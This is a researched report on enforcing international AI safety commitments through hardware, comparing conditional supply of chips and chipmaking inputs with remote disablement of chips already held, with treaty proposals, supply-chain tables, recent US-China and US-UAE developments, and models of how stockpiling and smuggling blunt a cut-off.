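# Withholding future supply or disabling remotely: two ways to enforce AI safety commitments

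## What is being enforced, and the two ways to enforce it

An AI safety commitment is a promise by a state or a company to limit or check its own AI development, for example by capping the size of its training runs or testing a model before release. Enforcement is what others do when somebody breaks the promise. Many ideas for enforcement work through hardware, because the most capable models need thousands of specialised chips. One is conditional supply, in which suppliers sell chips, rent out computing and give access to models only while the buyer keeps its promise. Another is remote disablement, which stops the chips a violator already has from working, without physical access to them.

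No binding international agreement on frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) existed in early December 2026, so no government had used either tool to enforce one. Much of the evidence on how these tools would work comes from export controls, nuclear fuel supply and economic sanctions.

### A state that breaks its cap

Suppose a state has joined a treaty that caps the size of training runs, the long computations in which developers produce models. A run's size is its compute, the total amount of calculation it uses, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on two numbers). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a realistic figure for the cap. This draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, would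 ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The cap is strict, since two open models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took roughly four and five times the 10²⁴ limit.

In this made-up case, the state owns 100,000 AI chips, which are processors built for training and running large models, and buys another 4,000 a month. It keeps them in data centres, buildings that supply thousands of chips with power, cooling and fast connections. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip of the past few years, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, the whole stock would reach the cap in about seven hours. Inspectors discover that the state has completed a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which took a day and a half, and has just started one a hundred times larger, which will take nearly five months.

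If the suppliers stop selling, nothing changes inside the data centres on the first day. After a month the state is short 4,000 chips, under 4% of what it would have had. The big run finishes on the chips already in place, about twelve days later than it would have with the extra deliveries, even assuming each new chip could have joined the run on arrival. After a year the loss is serious, but the run has been over for seven months. The state then has 100,000 chips instead of 148,000, about a third fewer, and the missing ones would have been the newest and fastest.

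If the chips instead contain a working lock that an outside party controls, the run stops on the first day, or a little later if the chips hold a temporary permission that must expire first. Any hospitals and banks that share the data centres also lose service, unless the enforcer can target individual chips. During the first month, the state either negotiates or has its engineers try to break the lock, which may well be in the firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and controls what it can do. The situation after a year depends mostly on whether the engineers succeeded. If they did, the penalty is over; otherwise, the state has 100,000 disabled chips and whatever replacements it has found elsewhere.

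Neither tool undoes the first training run, which produces a file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who has that file can run the model without its maker. Disabling the chips stops the state from running the model on them, but the state can still copy the file to any machine that can't be disabled remotely.

The two tools behave differently because withholding supply acts on a flow, the equipment a party receives per month or year, while remote disabling acts on a stock, the equipment it already holds. In the example, the stock equals 25 months of deliveries, so refusing supply takes a long time to hurt. A newcomer with 4,000 chips and the same monthly deliveries would lose half its expected capacity within the first month. The research group Epoch AI estimates the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips and attributes 1.12 million of them to China,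 according to figures compiled in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

### What a commitment can contain, and who enforces it

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory divide an international AI agreement into three parts: rules that define what the parties promise, an institution that settles disputes and penalises violations, and technical mechanisms that check and compel compliance. Withholding future supply and disabling remotely both belong to the third part. They are useless without the first two, because somebody has to define a breach and decide that one has occurred.

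A cap on training compute suits these tools best because it covers the same chips they act on. Scher and colleagues would also limit how many chips anyone may gather outside monitored facilities to the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. (Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so clusters of that size pose little threat to the cap.) They would restrict some research too, because better algorithms get a more capable model out of the same compute. The tools are less suited to enforcing that restriction, since a researcher can work out a new training method with few chips or none, and an embargo would hardly slow that work.

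Softer commitments include testing a model before release, reporting serious incidents and keeping a human in charge of certain decisions. A state can break any of these without using more chips than it declared. Withholding future supply or disabling chips remotely could still punish the breach, but the punishment would have no natural connection to it. Almost everyone would find it absurd to switch off a country's data centres over a late incident report.

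The simplest enforcer is a supplier state, which can act alone and quickly. It already has export controls, laws that forbid the sale of listed goods abroad without a licence. A coalition of states can cut off more sources of supply but has to agree first. An international body could make the decision instead of any one government, though it would still depend on member states to stop the shipments. Companies can also enforce commitments, either under government orders or under their own contracts. A chip maker can decline to ship, a cloud provider can close an account, and a model developer can withdraw access.

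Scher and colleagues choose a coalition led by the United States and China, the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. The enforcement measures include export controls on chips and chipmaking inputs, economic sanctions, visa bans and, if those fail, action to disrupt the offending project. This looks workable against a third country, which would face both powers at once and have few other suppliers. It looks much weaker if the violator is the United States or China, because the accused would sit on the council and the other power would be back to acting as a supplier state, or as a rival with nothing to withhold.

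### Why verification comes first

Verification means finding out whether a party keeps its commitment. In the example, the inspectors did this before anyone stopped a shipment or disabled a chip. Scher and colleagues make verification a key part of their draft because the parties do not trust each other. They describe three jobs: locating existing chips, tracking new ones as they leave the factory, and monitoring what the chips do.

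Locating existing chips is the hardest of these, at least if small clusters matter. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to an owning company, but the large facilities it has individually catalogued house only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. That many chips can reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, and a thousand chips, well below the satellite limit, can reach it in a month. Whistleblower tips, building permits and sales records may fill part of the gap, but small sites leave fewer traces of every kind. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips is the first part of the system to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

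The enforcer needs verification again to end the penalty. A punished state will claim that it is back in compliance, and unless somebody can check the claim, the suppliers have no good reason to resume deliveries and the state has no good reason to comply. Some promises are easier to check than others. Inspectors who watch the chips can confirm that no large training run is under way, but not that the state has deleted the forbidden model, because a copy of the weights fits on a few hard drives.

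Verification and enforcement overlap in one respect. Under the Scher draft, when inspectors cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, the operators power the chips off and the inspectors confirm that they stay off, even if nobody has broken a rule. Unlike remote disablement, this requires people on the site.

### Enforcing a promise and holding back a rival

Governments already refuse to sell AI chips, mostly for reasons other than enforcing safety commitments. On November 16, 2026, three days before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that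 American labs had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Bessent also said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the most advanced that China could buy under licence.

The November restrictions use the same instrument that an enforcer of safety commitments would, but they differ in how they can end. A state that loses its supply for exceeding a training cap can stop the run, let the inspectors in and start buying again. China has made no safety commitment that the restrictions could enforce, so it cannot get them lifted by keeping one. If the aim is to stay ahead of a rival, the restrictions make sense for as long as the rival is catching up, however well it behaves.

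The record of export controls can show how quickly a cut-off takes effect and how buyers get round it. It is much weaker evidence on whether a cut-off would persuade a state to change course, since the targets of existing controls were mostly not offered a deal. Existing controls also remove some of the leverage a later agreement would need, because a supplier cannot threaten to withdraw what it no longer sells. Bessent noted "a paucity of orders" from China even for the H200, which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chips.

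### How often treaty proposals include the tools

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements, published in 2024 and 2025, and recorded which measures each contains. They chose proposals that describe verification or enforcement in some detail and left out those that mainly design institutions. Their list uses the common name "kill switch" for a mechanism that disables a chip, while "offline licensing" makes a chip depend on a signed permission.

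| Measure | Proposals that include it (of 8) |
|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | 7 |
| Registry of chip locations | 7 |
| Tracking of chip production | 6 |
| Kill switches | 4 |
| Offline licensing of chips | 3 |
| Export controls on AI chips | 3 |
| Export controls on chip-making equipment | 2 |
| Limits on cloud access for non-parties | 1 |

The proposals cover how to catch a violator in far more depth than what to do next. Two of the eight, one by Wasil and colleagues and one by Baker and colleagues, contain none of the last five measures. Only two, the draft treaty and a catalogue of up to a hundred policies, include both kill switches and export controls on AI chips. Aaron Scher is the lead author of both, and wrote the catalogue with Thiergart. Only the draft treaty limits cloud access for outsiders.

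Even these counts probably overstate how much thought has gone into punishment, because an entry means only that a proposal includes the measure, whatever its purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten classify export controls as a way to keep new chips inside the monitored system, where the default is to deny any transfer to the outside. These controls are aimed at non-members. They would affect a member that broke its cap only if the others began to treat it as an outsider, and the comparison doesn't cover when or how they would. The comparison also leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which are likely to weigh more heavily against a kill switch than against a registry.

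### Where diplomacy stands

So far, the United States and China have agreed to little on AI risk beyond talking about it. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, announced that Xi's state visit to Washington in late September had resulted in a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House announced the same, using the Trump administration's preferred term, "super intelligence". Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) points out that the White House fact sheet does not say what would count as an incident. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Associated Press reported in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree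 to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the visit brought no major breakthroughs, but that some experts thought the smaller steps were important.

One Chinese description of the talks planned for November mentioned enforcement. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote that the talks could settle which incidents each side must report, how fast, and what should happen if a side fails to report (Wallstreetcn, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, "what the November AI dialogue will discuss"). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more modest plan, in which he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models and set up a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The arrangement involves no commitment to slow AI development, as ChinaTechNews noted in *US Treasury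 Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote that neither side had explained how this would work. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They were further apart on regulation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

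None of this sets a cap, requires a test or imposes a penalty. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Gilad Abiri was still proposing in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("what should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next") that future talks cover what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where, according to AsiaOne, the unfinished business is tariffs.

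## Making the supply of chips conditional on compliance

Refusing to sell a product hurts only buyers who cannot get it elsewhere. Most goods have many makers, and one of them will usually sell. AI chips are an exception for now, because making them takes several steps that only a few firms can perform.

### The firms and states that could refuse

Engineers first design the chip with specialised software. A factory, or "fab", then builds the circuits in layers on a thin disc of silicon. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which project the circuit patterns onto the silicon with light of a very short wavelength. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. A manufacturer mounts the processor and memory side by side on a common base, a step called packaging.

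The table lists the main firms outside China.

| Step | Main firms | Governments that could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, Germany |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States |
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands (also Germany and the United States, where ASML gets key parts) |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
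| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Taiwan, United States |

Some of these firms have almost no competition. Only ASML sells EUV machines. Scher and colleagues put TSMC's share of the most advanced processors for AI chips at around 90%. In late 2025, most AI chips came from one family of TSMC processes that perhaps two or three plants could run. Japan is missing from the table, but its firms supply much of the silicon, the chemicals and the other machines that fabs use. The United States has more power than the table shows, because its export laws also cover many foreign products that depend on American software or parts.

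An AI chip needs every one of these steps, so the enforcers have to block only one, but they have to block it completely. If South Korea stopped SK Hynix and Samsung from supplying a violator's chipmaker, Micron could take over some of the orders unless the United States stopped it too. The Netherlands could cut off the supply of EUV machines on its own.

A cut-off is more likely to work when there are few suppliers, because all of them have to join it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that many steps in making AI chips have one to three manufacturers, while each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59. If each supplier had a 90% chance of joining, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would join is 90% for one supplier, 73% for three, 53% for six, and about 0.2%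 for 59. Real suppliers don't decide independently, because one government can instruct several firms and put pressure on its allies, so the true odds are probably better.

The United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, according to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024). That share would not help them enforce commitments if the remaining countries could perform every step themselves, as China is trying to do. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature, but that governments would find it much harder to track new chips if production spread to more plants and suppliers.

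Which step to block depends on the violator. Most states buy finished chips, and nearly all the sellers outside China are American, so the United States could cut off such a state almost alone. If the violator makes its own chips, or a foreign chipmaker supplies it despite the embargo, the enforcers could block an earlier step by refusing to sell the chipmaker chipmaking machines or memory.

Taiwan complicates any treaty that relies on controlling chip fabrication. It makes most of the world's AI chips, but China claims it as a province and most states do not recognise it, so it probably could not sign. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement for chips similar to Taiwan's under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. It admits inspectors from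 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

### Four designs for conditional supply

Trager, Kreps and Harack described the earliest of the four designs in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* in 2023. An International AI Organization would certify countries that enforce regulation of civilian AI meeting agreed minimum standards. Members would refuse to import goods that integrate AI systems from an uncertified country, and could refuse to export specialised chips to it. Trade would resume once the country earned a certificate. Civil aviation already works in a similar way. A United Nations agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the US regulator can bar the airlines of a country that falls short.

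Under this design, the standards can include the trade bans themselves. A member that kept selling chips to an uncertified country would then risk its own certificate, which gives a reluctant supplier a reason to join the cut-off. The threat is probably weakest against the suppliers who matter most. If the Netherlands kept selling EUV machines to an uncertified country, the other members could hardly shut it out of the chip trade while their own fabs needed its machines. Trager and colleagues also exclude AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could move a forbidden training run into a defence laboratory without endangering its certificate.

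O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would require more of its members. They would regulate dangerous frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep high-risk AI away from non-members, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing. An international organisation would set the standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The organisation's experts would inspect members, members would review one another, and the most powerful states would also use their intelligence services and diplomacy. A state that failed to comply would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software, which it would presumably regain if readmitted.

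Expulsion is a severe penalty, so members would probably save it for gross breaches and tolerate smaller ones. O'Keefe also warns that a poorer member that receives chips or model weights as its share of the benefits could leave the agreement and keep them. O'Keefe expects the arrangement to work best while private companies do most frontier development, because governments may be less strict with their own projects than with a company's.

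Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is modeled on the NPT, which bars its members from exporting nuclear material to countries that do not accept IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting rules that guard against military use. Under the chips agreement, an International AI Agency would develop safeguards for AI and help monitor them. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not comply. To qualify, an importing state would have to align its domestic rules with the safeguards and keep track of its advanced chips.

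Belfield would build this in four phases:

1. Exporting states give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its owner in a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin.
2. Suppliers document every change of hands, and auditors check chips at random.
3. Chipmakers add security features to the hardware, possibly including remote controls.
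4. Members withhold advanced chips from states outside the system.

The order makes sense because an exporter that does not know where its chips go cannot tell whether refusing to supply them works. The first three phases would also strengthen today's export controls, so governments could start on them without agreeing to the fourth.

Belfield expects China to be outside the system at first, but argues that, unlike the existing controls, it would let China buy advanced chips by proving compliance. The proposal is vague about how a country would regain access. If the country returns to compliance, the participating states "can reassess". It would not know how much proof the exporters wanted or how long they would take, which weakens its reason to comply. Belfield also admits that the agreement would divide the world into states that are allowed the best chips and states that are not, and that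 large importers such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia could resent it.

Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues controls individual sales. The treaty's inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, would track each new AI chip from the fab to a monitored data centre, and any fab it could not track would have to stop making AI chips. Under Article V, members would announce each transfer at least 14 days ahead and wait for approval. The inspectorate would normally approve sales to members and refuse sales to everyone else.

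Chipmaking machines would face a stricter rule than chips. Sales of either to non-members would normally be refused, but even a sale of machines between members would need the consensus of the Executive Council, which would weigh the risk that the buyer might divert the machines or leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues treat the machines more strictly because an AI chip is useful for only a few years, while the machines can produce new chips for many years. They particularly fear that a country might join, build a chip industry with the members' help and then withdraw.

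Under this rule, the United States and China, as the first members of the Council, could each block any sale of AI chipmaking machines. China could stop ASML from delivering a machine to a fab in Arizona, and the United States could stop a delivery to Shanghai. The United States would probably find this hard to accept, because much of its present advantage comes from access to those machines.

Article VI is also less clear about punishment than about trade. Because each transfer needs approval, the inspectorate has an opportunity to withhold chips from a member that has broken its cap. But the article does not make a broken cap a ground for refusal, or specify how the member could regain normal treatment.

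In the earlier example, the state's second forbidden run would take nearly five months, so whether its supply could be cut off in time depends on who judges compliance. Under Trager and colleagues' design, certification would come too late if auditors visited once a year. Under O'Keefe's proposal, members would have to agree to expel the state, and under Belfield's, exporters would have to agree that it had not complied. The Coalition Technical Body could act fastest because it would already be handling every delivery, provided the other members let it refuse deliveries over the breach.

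### Withholding chips, machines, parts or servicing

If the example state buys its 4,000 chips a month abroad, a refusal to sell it finished chips takes effect with the first missed delivery. The loss keeps growing after the first year because the state cannot replace chips that wear out or become outdated.

Now suppose that the state makes the 4,000 chips a month in its own fab. An embargo on finished chips would not reduce that supply. An embargo on new chipmaking machines would stop the fab from expanding, but its present output would continue because the machines it already has can run for decades. A new lithography machine may take a year or more to build, ship, install and adjust, and a silicon wafer then spends roughly three months in the fab, so the state would not lose any chips until well over a year after the embargo began. An embargo on machines therefore does little to stop a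 training run already under way, but it is a good way to limit how much computing power a state will have in five or ten years.

Refusing spare parts and servicing should work faster. Advanced chipmaking machines need frequent maintenance, often by the manufacturer's own engineers, and many of their parts wear out. The fab would probably run normally until its spare parts ran low, then lose machines one after another and produce more faulty chips. How fast this happened would depend on how many parts it had and how good its own engineers were. If, for illustration, output fell by a tenth each month, the fab would make about 26,000 chips in the first year instead of 48,000, and would end the year at a little over 1,100 a month. Some chemicals that fabs use keep for only months, so refusing to supply those could hurt the fab even sooner.

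A fab that had lost half its machines would also probably need months of repairs, whereas a seller of finished chips can resume deliveries within days of a settlement. An enforcer that wants to reward quick compliance would therefore do better to withhold finished chips.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests two more penalties of this kind, withholding chip-design software and withholding firmware updates. A chipmaker without the software would struggle to develop its next generation of chips but could keep making its existing designs. Chips without updates would keep running, but their faults and security holes would go unrepaired. Equipment depends on parts, servicing and updates, so refusing them can wear down what a violator already has, though far more slowly than remote disablement.

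Cutting off servicing to fabs would harm bystanders more than an embargo on advanced AI chips. Belfield cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so an embargo on them would not affect ordinary electronics. The fabs that make AI chips also make smartphone processors, and without servicing they would stop producing both. That might put more pressure on the violator, but phone makers in other countries would also object.

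### Chips for the United Arab Emirates

The AI Acceleration Partnership, which the United States and the UAE agreed on in May 2025, already ties a supply of AI chips to conditions, though not to safety commitments. The same month, the Trump administration withdrew a Biden-era rule that would have sorted countries into tiers for buying AI chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended that the rule's replacement keep some form of tiers and use chips "as leverage to cut smart deals with geopolitical swing states".

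The UAE stands to receive a very large supply of chips. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* describes a 1-gigawatt AI data centre in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster. Five gigawatts would power about five million H100s. According to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*, the agreement reportedly allows the UAE to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company that leads the project.

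In return, the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and the data centres have to meet US security standards. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, traces the approach to a 2024 agreement between Microsoft and G42, and describes terms that include security standards, audits and joint oversight. G42 has built what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a controlled setting for sensitive technology that follows US cybersecurity standards. It has also explored a system that would let its American partners see how it manages the technology.

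The two governments meant to set up a working group within 30 days to monitor progress, but it first met on March 26, 2026, about ten months after the agreement. At that meeting, the United States repeated its commitment to "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). This is a supply assurance, a promise to keep delivering as long as the buyer complies. American officials called it "ironclad", but Chavez points out that it is not law.

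In November 2025 the United States approved G42's purchase of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H100. In May 2026, a year after the agreement, the UAE's ambassador confirmed the first delivery of advanced Nvidia chips, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Until then, American officials could put pressure on the UAE by not issuing a licence.

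They gave up much of that control on July 10, 2026. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE government, G42, its affiliate Core42 and American companies in the country no longer need licences for AI chips and servers. The UAE became the first Arab country in A:5, a group of trusted destinations under US export law, according to Ata (2026) in *Major US boost for UAE*. Mattone (2026) reports in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* ("Trump unblocks chips for the Emirates despite the Chinese risk") that G42 may buy without limit but still faces one large condition, which is to become an American company within nine months, or by about April 2027.

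The change makes a small penalty harder to impose. When each sale needed a licence, officials could delay a single shipment over a missed audit. Now they would have to change the rules for a company or for the whole country. The Commerce Department justified the change by citing the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there. None of these reasons concerned how G42 develops AI.

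Chavez notes that the security terms mostly guard against diversion, in which American technology reaches someone the United States has not approved, above all in China. The terms may not fully prevent it, since Mattone reports that critics fear Chinese customers could rent the computing power while the chips stay in Abu Dhabi. None of the published terms caps the size of a training run or requires a safety test before release, so G42 could apparently pass every security audit while training a model that a safety agreement would forbid.

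The UAE case suggests that a rich buyer will accept audits and foreign oversight if it gets enough chips in return. If a safety commitment were added, the auditors who now check how well G42 protects the chips and who has access to them would also have to find out what the chips compute. The UAE could reasonably object to a training cap when the United States sets none for its own developers.

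## Stockpiles, smuggling and home production

A state that expects to lose its supply of AI chips can buy extra in advance. After the cut-off, it can try to smuggle chips in or make its own. How soon the cut-off hurts also depends on how quickly software improves and how quickly everyone else adds chips.

### How long a cut-off takes to bite

Start with a complete cut-off, with no smuggling and no home production. Let S be the number of chips the target holds, and d the share it loses each year because chips fail or cost too much to run. Let A be the yearly gain in software efficiency, so that A = 6 means developers can get the same result next year with a sixth of the compute. Let G be the factor by which everyone else's compute grows each year. After t years:

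- The target has S(1 − d)ᵗ chips.
- With better software, those chips do (A(1 − d))ᵗ times as much useful work as the original stock did.
- The target's compute relative to everyone else's is ((1 − d)/G)ᵗ times what it was. For a party with a small part of the world's compute, this is nearly the same as the change in its share of the total.

If S = 1 million, d = 10%, A = 6 and G = 2.3, then after two years the target has 810,000 chips, which do about 29 times as much useful work as the original million did at the start. Its share of world compute has fallen to about 15% of what it was. The value of A is from Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

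The 10% loss rate is an assumption, but changing it makes little difference over two years. The target's useful compute would grow 32-fold if it lost 5% of its chips a year, and 23-fold if it lost 20%.

G matters more, and better figures exist for it. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's total compute has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. More recent growth may be slower. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, gives a factor of 2.6 for total compute. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the compute sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total stock will gradually slow to 2.5 as well.

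Li's figure of 4.6 measures how much work the world's chips can do when they run AI agents. New chips are better at running agents than their raw speed suggests, so a stockpile of old chips falls behind faster.

| Measure of growth elsewhere | G | Target's share after two years, compared with its original share |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up example | 2.3 | 15% |
| Compute sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 13% |
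| Total compute, over one year | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total compute, since 2022 | 3.3 | 7% |
| Capacity to run AI agents, over one year | 4.6 | 4% |

The target's share of the world's compute falls faster with any of the sourced figures than in the example. With the figure of 3.3, a state that began with 5% would have about 0.4% two years later.

The growth rate of software efficiency is the least certain of the four numbers. Barnett cites estimates that efficiency grows by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The remaining 810,000 chips would do about 7 times as much work as the original stock at the lowest estimate and about 2,900 times as much at the highest.

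The target may gain less from A than everyone else. Developers improve their methods partly by reading each other's papers and reusing each other's code, and a state cut off from that exchange would have to find more of the improvements itself. It would also have fewer chips to test them on. It could recover some of the loss by distillation, which means training its own model on a better model's outputs. Even if its software efficiency only doubled each year, its useful compute would more than triple in two years. Its useful compute would shrink only if efficiency improved by less than about 11% a year, far below the range Barnett cites.

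Suppose that a dangerous model takes 100 times as much compute, measured with today's software, as the target can put into one training run. The target's stock grows 3.3-fold a year, at the same rate as the world's, if there is no cut-off, and shrinks by 10% a year if the cut-off is complete. The table shows how long it takes in each case before the target can train the model.

| Yearly software gain | Without a cut-off | With a cut-off | Delay |
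|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 1.5 years | 2.7 years | 1.2 years |
| 3 times | 2.0 years | 4.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 2 times | 2.4 years | 7.8 years | 5.4 years |

So a cut-off makes a party fall behind its rivals, but it does not keep that party below a fixed danger level. The cut-off may be enough if the other states mainly fear being overtaken. If any state that trains a model at that danger level would endanger everyone, the cut-off only delays the danger, and the delay is much longer when the target's software improves slowly.

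A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would also have to fall by a factor of A every year to keep ruling out the same models. With A at 6, it would be about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP after two years. The 16 H100s that the draft treaty allows outside monitored facilities could reach that in 50 days, compared with five years for the original cap. Barnett thinks governments would probably have to restrict some AI research to hold back AI for more than a few months. Otherwise a single consumer graphics chip might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and controls on compute would be useless.

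### Buying ahead

A party that expects a cut-off can increase its stock, S, beforehand. At G = 3.3 and d = 10%, doubling the stock postpones the loss of standing by only about six months. To gain a full year, the party would need 3.7 times as many chips. Finished chips are poorly suited to stockpiling because they fall so far behind newer ones while in storage.

Hoarding works better over a shorter period. The state in the earlier example, which has 100,000 chips and buys 4,000 a month, could double its orders for six months before breaking its cap. The extra 24,000 chips would replace the first six months of refused deliveries, and the big training run takes less than five months. Suppliers would see the orders double, and they could reduce the danger by limiting each buyer's monthly purchases, though honest buyers with growing businesses would complain.

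China has had several chances to buy chips before new rules took effect, because the United States has tightened its controls step by step. The first broad rule, in October 2022, covered Nvidia's best AI chips. Nvidia then designed slower versions for China, including the H800, and a second rule covered those a year later. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia sold about 7,000 H800s in the first quarter of 2023, 32,000 in the second and 57,000 in the third. It sold 20,000 in the fourth, when the second rule took effect.

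The growth in H800 sales before the deadline is weaker evidence of stockpiling than it seems. H800 sales grew by 76% between the second and third quarters, but sales of the H100 and H200, which Nvidia could not sell to China, grew by 72%. Buyers everywhere wanted more AI chips that summer, so the Chinese figures alone aren't enough to distinguish stockpiling from ordinary demand.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, sold even better. Epoch estimates sales of about 963,000 in 2024, with more than twice as many in the last quarter as in the first. Epoch counts the year's sales as only about 144,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s with the same total peak speed. The controls had made each chip going to China much weaker without reducing the number of chips.

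The case for stockpiling is far stronger for memory. Epoch AI reports that Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted its sale in December 2024. That was enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If so, the restriction will have taken up to two years to have its full effect on production.

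A stockpile of parts also has drawbacks. Most of the memory Huawei saved is an older type that does not fit its newest design, so Huawei has to keep making an older chip, the Ascend 910C, to use it up. Huawei also stockpiled foreign processors. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, found that TSMC had made the processors inside the vast majority of 910C chips and of their predecessor, the 910B.

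Chipmaking machines are the best thing to stockpile, because a factory can keep using them, while stockpiled memory runs out. Chinese chipmakers bought large numbers of lithography machines in 2023, before Dutch licensing rules took full effect at the start of 2024. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has kept growing since. SemiAnalysis conservatively put its advanced capacity at 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 and expected 80,000 in 2027. But without the newest machines, SMIC still fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC.

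Negotiators of an AI agreement would face the same problem on a larger scale. Talks might last years, and every state could see a cap coming. Barnett warns that governments might stockpile compute before a ban to keep some of it unmonitored afterwards. These purchases would not violate the agreement, because they would happen before it existed. Counting each state's chips on the day the agreement took effect would therefore be too late to account for them, unless suppliers had kept good sales records from the start of the talks.

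### Smuggled chips

Smuggling adds a flow of chips that the first calculation left out. A target with a million chips that loses 10% a year needs only 100,000 smuggled chips a year to keep its stock constant. If world compute grows 3.3-fold a year (G = 3.3), the target would need 2.4 million smuggled chips in the first year to keep its share, and more each year after that. Smuggling on a realistic scale can therefore protect a state's ability to train large models but cannot let it keep pace with its rivals.

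The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a US think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of around 140,000. These chips would have provided between 1% and 40% of China's computing capacity for training, with a median of 10%. The ranges are wide because CNAS extrapolated from known cases with a statistical model rather than adding up confirmed ones.

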